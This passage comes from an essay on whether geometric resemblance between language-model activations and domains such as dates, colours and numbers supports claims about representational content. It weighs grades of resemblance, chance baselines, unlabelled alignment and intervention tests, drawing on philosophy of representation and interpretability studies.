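Cowley and colleagues use only ranks because the two domains may differ in scale and cosine distance stops tracking differences in meaning when concepts are far apart. They cite Modell and colleagues for the view that the rank order still holds. But that theory guarantees the order only for nearby values, and on the curve from 1900 to 2000 above, it does not hold for distant ones. Cowley and colleagues also avoid fitting a mapping between the domains, since a mapping fitted in many dimensions can show structure that is not there.

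At layer 10, the correlation between water and Celsius moves was 0.62. Shuffling the concepts 5,000 times gave an average correlation of 0.31, and no shuffle reached 0.62. The average was above zero because moves that share an endpoint tend to be similar. Corresponding moves were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.07, so the agreement did not come mainly from a shared direction for "warmer".

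Three metaphors also scored above chance: argument as war, ideas as food and importance as size. The result for food lost significance at layer 10 without one pair whose vector was ineffective. Only 2 of 10 comparisons between professions, such as medicine and law, were significant. The main results recurred in two models with 32 billion parameters.

This is partial ordinal agreement between angles rather than distances, and it may require little more than a shared order. On a circular arc, a move is parallel to the tangent at its midpoint, so the angle between two moves depends on how far apart their midpoints are. Two arcs with the same items in the same order will show some agreement even if they space the items differently. The two domains the study compares are also both inside the model, so they could distort real temperatures in the same way.

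### The cases by grade

| Domain | Evidence | Grade supported |
|---|---|---|
| Colour names | CKA of 0.20 to 0.26 with CIELAB at the best layer | Weak agreement of distances, short of any full grade |
| Hues | A loop in the order of the colour wheel | Topological, in selected components |
| Places and dates | Linear probes with R² up to 0.91 | Approximately metric for a fitted projection, none established for the whole space |
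| Years in GPT-2 | Nearly perfect order along a curve, with recent years spread out | Topological |
| Days of the year | Path lengths correlate with intervals at 0.97 | Approximately metric along a curve in selected components |
| Numbers, compared by difference | RSA of 0.51 to 0.69 | Order of the items, with partial agreement of distance ranks |
| Numbers, compared by ratio | RSA of 0.93 to 0.96 | Nearly ordinal |
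| Water and Celsius | Rank correlation of 0.62, against 0.31 by chance | Partly ordinal, between two domains in the model |

The two approximately metric results depend on selecting part of the activation space, by fitting a probe or keeping a few components. They could matter to a later layer that uses the same part, but they do not describe the distances that RSA or CKA would measure across the whole layer. The result for ratios of numbers does not depend on selection, but it holds for a logarithmic scale, on which the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 500 to 1,000.

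## How strong must a resemblance be to support a claim about content?

A match between a layer and a domain is evidence only if it could have failed to occur. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman showed how easy this condition is to overlook. Bertrand Russell had argued that perception reveals only the structure of the external world, meaning the pattern of relations among things but not what those relations are. Newman replied that we would then know only how many things the world contains, because one can always define relations that give a collection any structure, provided it has the right number of members (Isaac 2019, *The Allegory of Isomorphism*).

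The same trick works on a network. Suppose a layer places the four events at 0, 1, 3 and 7. Pair the events with a turnip, a leek, an onion and a carrot, and define the "v-distance" between two vegetables as the distance between the patterns for their events. The layer now matches the vegetables perfectly at the metric grade, as it would match any other four vegetables in any order. Shea (2013), in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, gives the general recipe. If I pairs each vehicle with an object, and f is any function that takes one vehicle to another, then

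g(y) = I(f(I⁻¹(y)))

is a function on the objects that mirrors f exactly. It goes back from an object to its vehicle, applies f, and returns to the objects.

The recipe stops working once someone names both relations in advance. In Shea's example, parents and their children sit in a circle at a music class. Nothing guarantees that the child on a given child's left belongs to the parent on that parent's left, so learning that this is the case is informative. Date intervals and CIELAB distances also exist before anyone examines a network, so Newman's objection doesn't apply to comparisons with them. The objection regains some force when a researcher tries several layers, distance measures and rescalings of the domain and reports the combination that fits.

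Isaac adds that there should be a reason to expect the mapping, such as a mechanism that produces it. When Hubel and Wiesel began recording from the visual cortex of cats, they knew that the wiring from the eye carried the structure of the scene inwards. This justified looking for a correspondence long before anyone could have measured one. They did not yet know which features the cells responded to, and they tried spots of light and other images without success until a slide slipped in the projector and its moving edge made a cell fire.

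### What a match is worth at each grade

Even when the relations are fixed in advance, some match by chance, and this happens more often at the weaker grades of resemblance. In Isaac's example, which uses infinite sets, one can pair the whole numbers one-to-one with the fractions, but no such pairing preserves their order, because there is always a fraction between any two fractions and no whole number between 2 and 3.

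For a finite example, suppose that a layer unrelated to the four events places each one at a random point on a line, with every point in some interval equally likely. The table gives the probability that these points match the true dates (0, 1, 3 and 7) in various respects.

| What has to match | Probability |
|---|---|
| Each event has its own position | Certain |
| The events are in date order, forwards or backwards | 1 in 12 |
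| All six distances have the right rank order | 1 in 96 |
| Each gap between successive events is within 50 per cent of its true share of the whole span | 1 in 147 |
| Each gap is within 10 per cent of its true share | 1 in 3,675 |

The second row follows because 2 of the 24 possible sequences are acceptable. For the distance ranks to match as well, the gap between C and D must exceed the other two gaps combined, which has a probability of 1/4. The gap between A and B must also be smaller than the gap between B and C, which halves that probability to 1/8.

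A perfect match in order is therefore weaker evidence against chance than a match in distances where each distance may be wrong by half. So a high score at a weak grade, such as the ordinal, can support a claim about content less than a moderate score at a stronger grade, such as the metric.

Stronger grades of resemblance are less likely to arise by chance, but this advantage matters less as the number of items grows. Even ten events would fall into date order by chance only once in 1.8 million times. But a layer can also put events in the right order for reasons unrelated to representing dates, and a larger sample does not rule those out.

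### Closer than chance

The weakest standard is that a score should be higher than shuffled items would produce. This rules out chance resemblances, provided that the null baseline suits the measure. With enough items, though, almost any real connection between two systems meets this standard, even a very slight one.

*Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2023) used 93 colours and ratings of how different the two colours in a pair look. The ratings came from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness. The two groups' average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.57, which is far above chance for so many colours, even though colour-blind people have trouble distinguishing colours that the other group tells apart easily. A correlation above chance is therefore not enough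 to establish that two systems represent colours in the same way.

### As close as two individuals of a kind

Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose that a model should be as similar to a brain as brains are to one another. Alan Turing's original test asks whether a machine's behaviour is indistinguishable from a person's. Their version adds internal activity and works as follows:

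1. Choose a measure of distance between two sets of responses, and correct it for noise.
2. Compute the distance between every pair of animals, and between the model and each animal.
3. Compare the two sets of distances with a statistical test, such as a rank-sum test.
4. Pass the model if the test finds no significant difference and the model's distances are not systematically larger.

Some models of vision come close to this standard. Feather and colleagues report that models predict activity in an area of monkey visual cortex, and in mouse visual cortex, about 90 per cent as well as one animal's activity predicts another's. Models of the monkey's dorsomedial frontal cortex fall far short, as do models of human hearing when measured by RSA.

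With few animals, the statistical test may be unable to reject a model. Three animals provide three distances between animals and three between the model and an animal. Even if every model-to-animal distance is larger than every distance between animals, a two-sided rank-sum test gives a p-value of 0.1, which is not significant. Only the direct comparison of averages or medians could then reject the model.

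Real differences between individuals also make the test easier to pass, just as they lower the noise ceiling. Suppose that after correction for noise, any two people's dissimilarity matrices correlate at 0.64, because each combines a common pattern with personal quirks. The common pattern then correlates with each person's matrix at √0.64, or 0.8. A model that correlates at 0.64 with everyone passes the test. If it shares nobody's quirks, it correlates with the common pattern at 0.64/0.8, or 0.8, which leaves 36 per cent of the variance in that pattern unexplained. A model that captured the common pattern exactly would correlate with each person at 0.8, higher than people correlate with one another.

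Feather and colleagues respond to the charge of leniency by attributing the problem to poor data. They recommend measuring how agreement between animals grows as researchers record more neurons or show more stimuli, to learn whether a model has passed only because the data are limited. This is sensible, but it does not address individual differences, which remain however much data researchers collect.

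For questions of content, the choice of measure matters more. Feather and colleagues let the user choose it and say that each measure defines a separate test, so a model could pass at the topological grade and fail at the metric one. The comparison also leaves out the domain, so a model that learned from the same faulty textbook as the people would pass while sharing their mistakes. The standard can still show how much resemblance to expect. If people's colour judgments agree with one another at 0.8, it would be unreasonable to require 0.95 from a network.

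### Close enough to pair the items without labels

RSA starts from the knowledge that row 5 of both matrices is, say, turquoise. A stricter test hides the labels and tries to recover the pairing from the distances alone. Gromov-Wasserstein alignment does this by minimising

Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ,

where Dᵢⱼ is the dissimilarity between items i and j in one system, D′ₖₗ is that between k and l in the other, and Γᵢₖ is the weight that pairs i with k. If every item has exactly one partner, this means finding the pairing with the smallest total squared mismatch between distances. The researcher then restores the labels and counts how many items found their true partners.

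In the four-event example, suppose we divide each arrangement's distances by its longest distance. For 0, 1, 3, 7 and 0, 2, 5, 11, the correct pairing has the smallest mismatch, so the method recovers all four events. For 0, 1, 3, 7 and 0, 6, 9, 10, the correct pairing has a total squared mismatch of 0.86 over the six pairs of events, but reversing the second arrangement reduces it to 0.006. The method therefore pairs A with D and B with C, and gets every event wrong even though both arrangements are in date order. So a shared order is not enough to recover the events without labels.

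Kawakita and colleagues applied this method to the 93 colours. They asked the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the dissimilarity of pairs of colours given as hexadecimal codes. They also computed distances in two colour spaces, the RGB space of computer screens and CIELAB. The table compares each model and colour space with the people who had typical colour vision. Guessing would match about one colour.

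| Compared with typical colour vision | Rank correlation (RSA) | Colours matched, out of 93 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 85 |
| CIELAB | 0.71 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11 |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5 |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7 |

GPT-4's correlation is only slightly higher than CIELAB's, but GPT-4 matched 85 colours, compared with 4 for CIELAB. Kawakita and colleagues conclude that correlations can hide differences in fine structure, and that colour spaces do not adequately capture human colour similarity.

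The first conclusion is well supported, but the second goes too far. A small change in the distances can sharply reduce the number of correct matches, because the method returns the pairing with the smallest mismatch, and a wrong pairing may have a slightly smaller mismatch than the correct one. A correlation of 0.71 shows that CIELAB and human judgments agree substantially, whatever pairing the method returns. The search can also get stuck at a pairing that is not the best one, which is why Kawakita and colleagues ran it 500 times from different starting points. Four matches are also more than chance would usually produce. If each colour had a 1 in 93 chance of being matched correctly, four or more correct matches would occur only about 2 per cent of the time.

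Even a perfect metric match can fail this test if the structure is symmetrical. Twelve evenly spaced hues on a circle fit another such circle equally well in 24 ways (12 rotations and 12 reflections). Picking one of the 24 at random gets one hue right on average, the same as pairing the hues at random. Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues (2026) prove the general result under idealised conditions in *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations*. When two models assign the same distances to the data, the pairing can be recovered if and only if every rearrangement that moves anything changes the distances or how densely the data fill the space.

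Syrota and colleagues illustrate how the pairing can fail with a sphere covered evenly with data, which looks the same after any rotation. One dense patch rules out most rotations, a second patch leaves only a reflection, and a suitably placed third patch rules that out too. They prove that almost any unevenness is enough. But some popular training methods push a network's patterns towards an even spread over a sphere, which removes the unevenness the pairing depends on.

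Success is therefore strong evidence of detailed resemblance, while failure may mean only that the structure is symmetrical or that the search went wrong. Partial success is also informative: in *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception*, people's visual judgments of materials matched their verbal descriptions by category, but not item by item.

Any domain that happens to have the same irregular shape still passes the test. The colour results also do not concern vehicles, because Kawakita and colleagues compared the ratings that GPT-4 produced and had no access to its activations. Whether its internal states have the same structure remains open. In *Is my "red" your "red"?* (2025), the same team aligned the judgments of people with typical colour vision without using labels, but only as group averages. According to a University of Tokyo press release, the researchers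 have yet to align one individual with another.

### Closer than rival structures

Kawakita and colleagues included RGB and CIELAB because a correlation with human judgments means little if a simple formula does as well. Likewise, if a layer matches colour space at 0.4, the match supports a claim about colour content only to the extent that other structures the layer might mirror would have scored lower.

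Suppose the rival is the statistics of colour words, meaning which words occur in similar contexts. A layer that copied those statistics would also resemble colour space to some degree. If the layer correlates with the word statistics at 0.5, the word statistics correlate with colour space at 0.7, and nothing else connects the layer to colour, the layer's expected correlation with colour space is 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.35. If the word statistics correlate with colour space at only 0.2, the expected correlation is 0.1.

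Now suppose that a layer which mirrors colour itself would score 0.4 on average, and that under either hypothesis the score varies from sample to sample like a normal distribution with a standard deviation σ of 0.1. When the observed score is exactly 0.4, the likelihood ratio in favour of colour is

exp((0.4 − r)²/2σ²),

where r is the score that the rival predicts. The table also shows the probability of the colour hypothesis for someone who considered the two equally likely beforehand.

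| Rival's prediction | Likelihood ratio | Probability of colour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90 | 99% |
| 0.35 | 1.13 | 53% |

The score is 0.4 in both rows, which is four standard deviations above chance if unrelated layers score 0 on average. But in the second row, that score hardly favours colour over words.

If more data reduces σ to 0.02, the ratio against a rival that predicts 0.35 rises from 1.13 to 23. It is often easier to lower the rival's prediction by choosing colours for which the two structures differ. An ideal pair would look alike but have names that occur in very different contexts.

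The colour hypothesis must also predict a score. If a layer that mirrored colour would score 0.8 and a rival hypothesis predicts 0.1, an observed score of 0.4 is four standard deviations below the first figure but only three above the second. The evidence then favours the rival by 33 to 1, even though the score is four times what the rival predicts.

These ratios show why the grade and the score have to be weighed together. If a layer's states form a perfect ring but the word statistics also form a ring, the ratio is 1, and the topological match doesn't distinguish the claim about content from the rival explanation based on word statistics. But a metric score of 0.4 can distinguish them if the rival explanation predicts 0.1.

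The standard rules out only structures that someone has thought of and measured. It also cannot distinguish two domains that have the same relations among the same items.

### Close enough to matter for success

None of these standards requires the system to use the resemblance, though philosophers who ground representation in structure usually do. Williams quotes three conditions from Lee and Calder (2023): the system undertakes a task, the outcome depends on a component that resembles things relevant to the task, and success depends on how close the resemblance is. Artiga describes a similar test, which he credits to Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017) and to Shea. If strengthening the correspondence makes success more likely and weakening it makes success less likely, that is evidence that the system exploits it.

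A cell in a cricket's ear fails the test because the cricket uses each state of the cell but ignores the relation between the states. Suppose the cell fires 50 times as fast when it picks up a bat's ultrasound as when it doesn't. We can map the relation between the two firing rates onto a relation between the two sounds. But if a drug raised the ratio to 100 and the cell still switched on and off at the right moments, the cricket would escape just as often.

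Artiga thinks that, for a similar reason, the map-like layout of the primary visual cortex may not support a claim about content. Neighbouring cells there respond to neighbouring parts of the scene, but perhaps only because short connections use less energy. If so, moving the cells while keeping their connections would not make vision worse.

Bees that learn which colours go with nectar have a resemblance strong enough to support a claim about content. If a child paints the flowers in a garden pink, the bees nearby form a strong link between pink and nectar, which no longer helps them find nectar once the paint has gone. Bees beside a field of sunflowers learn a link between colour and nectar that lasts. The bees' success depends on whether the strength of the link they learn matches how stable the connection between colour and nectar is in the world.

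To test whether resemblance to the domain makes a network more accurate, an experimenter has to change the resemblance directly. Comparing trained networks is not enough, because longer training may increase both resemblance and accuracy even if the resemblance contributes nothing to the accuracy.

### Text or world

Language models make this standard difficult to apply, because many of them have contact only with text. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the problem with an octopus that listens in on a telegraph cable between two islands. It learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually replies so convincingly that one islander doesn't notice that the messages no longer come from the other. Bender and Koller conclude that the octopus cannot know what "coconut" means, because it has never encountered one.

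Williams argues that a structural match between a model and the world is not enough to support a claim about content. The match could be a coincidence, or it could be a by-product if the model exploits a match with the statistics of text and those statistics happen to match the world. The by-product explanation could account for the modest agreement between colour terms and colour space, since people use "turquoise" and "navy" in ways that partly reflect how the colours look.

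Williams therefore asks about the two parts of Shea's definition of an exploited relation separately. One question is whether later processing is sensitive to the relation among vehicles.

Some evidence suggests that language models are sensitive to certain relations. Williams describes work by Merullo and colleagues, who found that models answer questions about capital cities partly by adding a particular vector to a country's pattern. When they took the vector that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" and added it to the pattern for "China", the model was pushed towards "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37 per cent of cases. The finding also concerns one fixed offset, so it does not establish that models respond to distances in general.

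The other question is whether a match with the world, rather than with something else, explains the model's success. The answer depends on what counts as success. Language models first learn to predict the next piece of text, and at this stage only the probability of the text matters. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and most people didn't notice, "Warsaw" would remain the right prediction. Many models are then trained further using people's ratings of their answers for qualities such as honesty. Williams argues that after this stage, true answers count as successes because they are true.

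He does not think that training on prediction rules out content about the world. A model might work out the facts as a step towards predicting what people write, including people who get the facts wrong. To test this, he proposes tightening a layer's match with the world and its match with text separately, then comparing the effects. This requires cases where relations in text differ from those in the world. For example, Australia probably appears in text with Sydney more often than with its capital, Canberra. If the model relies on the real relation between countries and capitals, then in some layer, moving the patterns towards that relation should help more than moving them towards the textual one.

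None of the studies Williams discusses includes the full comparison. Chen and colleagues (2023) came closest. They fitted probes for latitude and longitude to two language models, then pushed the activations for city names towards or away from the positions the probes implied. Pushing them away made the models much worse at naming the country a city is in, while pushing them closer helped only slightly.

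Williams has two reservations. First, these models had been through only the first stage of training, so he thinks their success should be measured by how probable their text is, not by whether its geography is true. Second, Chen and colleagues did not test a rival correspondence with patterns of words. The damage is what one would expect if the models used geography, but moving activations away from their usual positions might be just as harmful if they used only text, so the likelihood ratio might be close to one.

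### Swapping states between networks

Similar experiments can compare two networks. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, learns a rotation for each network that gathers the activity relevant to the task onto a few axes. He then moves that activity from one network to the other and checks whether the second behaves accordingly. For two networks of equal width, with patterns **h**₁ and **h**₂ and rotations **Q**₁ and **Q**₂, the second network receives

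**h**₂′ = **Q**₂⁻¹[(**I** − **D**)**Q**₂**h**₂ + **DQ**₁**h**₁],

where **D** keeps the relevant axes and removes the others. In one task, a network sees a number of tokens and has to produce the same number of responses. If the first network has seen five tokens and the second has seen two, a successful swap should make the second produce five responses.

A high RSA or CKA score would not establish this. Grant's method is also stricter than stitching, which feeds one network's activity into another through a fitted mapping. Stitching works in only one direction, and according to Grant, researchers have stitched together networks trained on notably different tasks.

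But a successful swap shows only that two networks use interchangeable states for five. As with the cricket, each network may use its state for each number and ignore the relations among those states, including their distances. To test a grade, an experimenter must change the relations themselves. Suppose a network judges which of two intervals between events is longer. The experimenter could move its patterns from 0, 1, 3, 7 to 0, 2, 5, 11, which keeps the distance ranks, and then to 0, 6, 9, 10, which keeps only the sequence. If accuracy holds after the first change and falls after the second, the network probably relies on the ranks. As a control, the experimenter should move the patterns equally far in random directions, because any large disturbance might reduce accuracy.

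### Does exploited resemblance fix content?

A resemblance that a system exploits may not give the system's states their content. Shea raises this problem for the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who requires a system of representations to be isomorphic to what it represents. In a honeybee's dance, the angle from the vertical corresponds to the direction of nectar relative to the sun. Millikan holds that this correspondence is the basic representing relation, and that biological purpose mainly explains how a dance can be wrong.

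Shea argues the reverse. Biological purpose determines what each dance represents, roughly through the conditions under which dances of that kind helped bees survive. Once every dance has a content, his recipe for g guarantees an isomorphism between dances and directions, whatever the contents are. The isomorphism therefore follows from the assignment of content and does not help to determine it.

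This is persuasive for isomorphism in the loose sense, but the dance also preserves a specific relation, since turning the dance by ten degrees turns the indicated direction by ten degrees. Even if no bee has ever danced at exactly 84 degrees, such a dance would have a content, and the history of other dances determines that content only with a rule that extends to new angles. Shea accepts that this ability to represent new cases needs an explanation, and looks for one in a more restrictive relation than bare isomorphism. So a natural relation like rotation can help determine what a dance represents, even if purpose ties the dances to nectar.

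Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, raises a different objection, that exploited resemblance is too common to set mental representation apart. William Ramsey had distinguished structural representations, such as maps, from mere detectors, such as the metal strip in a thermostat. Morgan replies that the strip also exploits a structural match, which agrees with O'Brien's account of the thermostat. He argues that anything that qualifies as a structural representation also qualifies as a detector, and vice versa, and that even plants contain structural representations.

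Artiga replies that Morgan's argument depends on a loose notion of use, and that a simple detector like the cricket's cell fails the test of strengthening and weakening. This reply restores a distinction between detectors and maps, but sets the threshold for maps lower than Ramsey wanted, since associative learning in bees counts as a structural representation. It also implies that if a network's next layer processes one pattern at a time, many of the geometrical matches that researchers report may be only orderly arrangements of detectors.

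Artiga also worries about the stricter definitions, which require either a component that responds to relations or the ability to use a map offline, as when a rat plans a route before setting out. He accepts that correspondence helps to explain success. But simple detectors also depend on correspondence, and few people regard them as clear cases of representation. The rat's map may therefore be a clear case because the rat uses it to plan, which involves places it is not currently perceiving.

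One can reply that the two are not independent, because planning with a badly distorted map would lead the rat to the wrong place. More importantly, Artiga's worry is about what makes something a representation, and he sets aside what fixes its content. Offline planning might show that a rat's place cells represent places without showing which place each cell represents. If planning relies on the distances between those places, an assignment of places to cells that gets the distances right explains the rat's success better than one that scrambles them.
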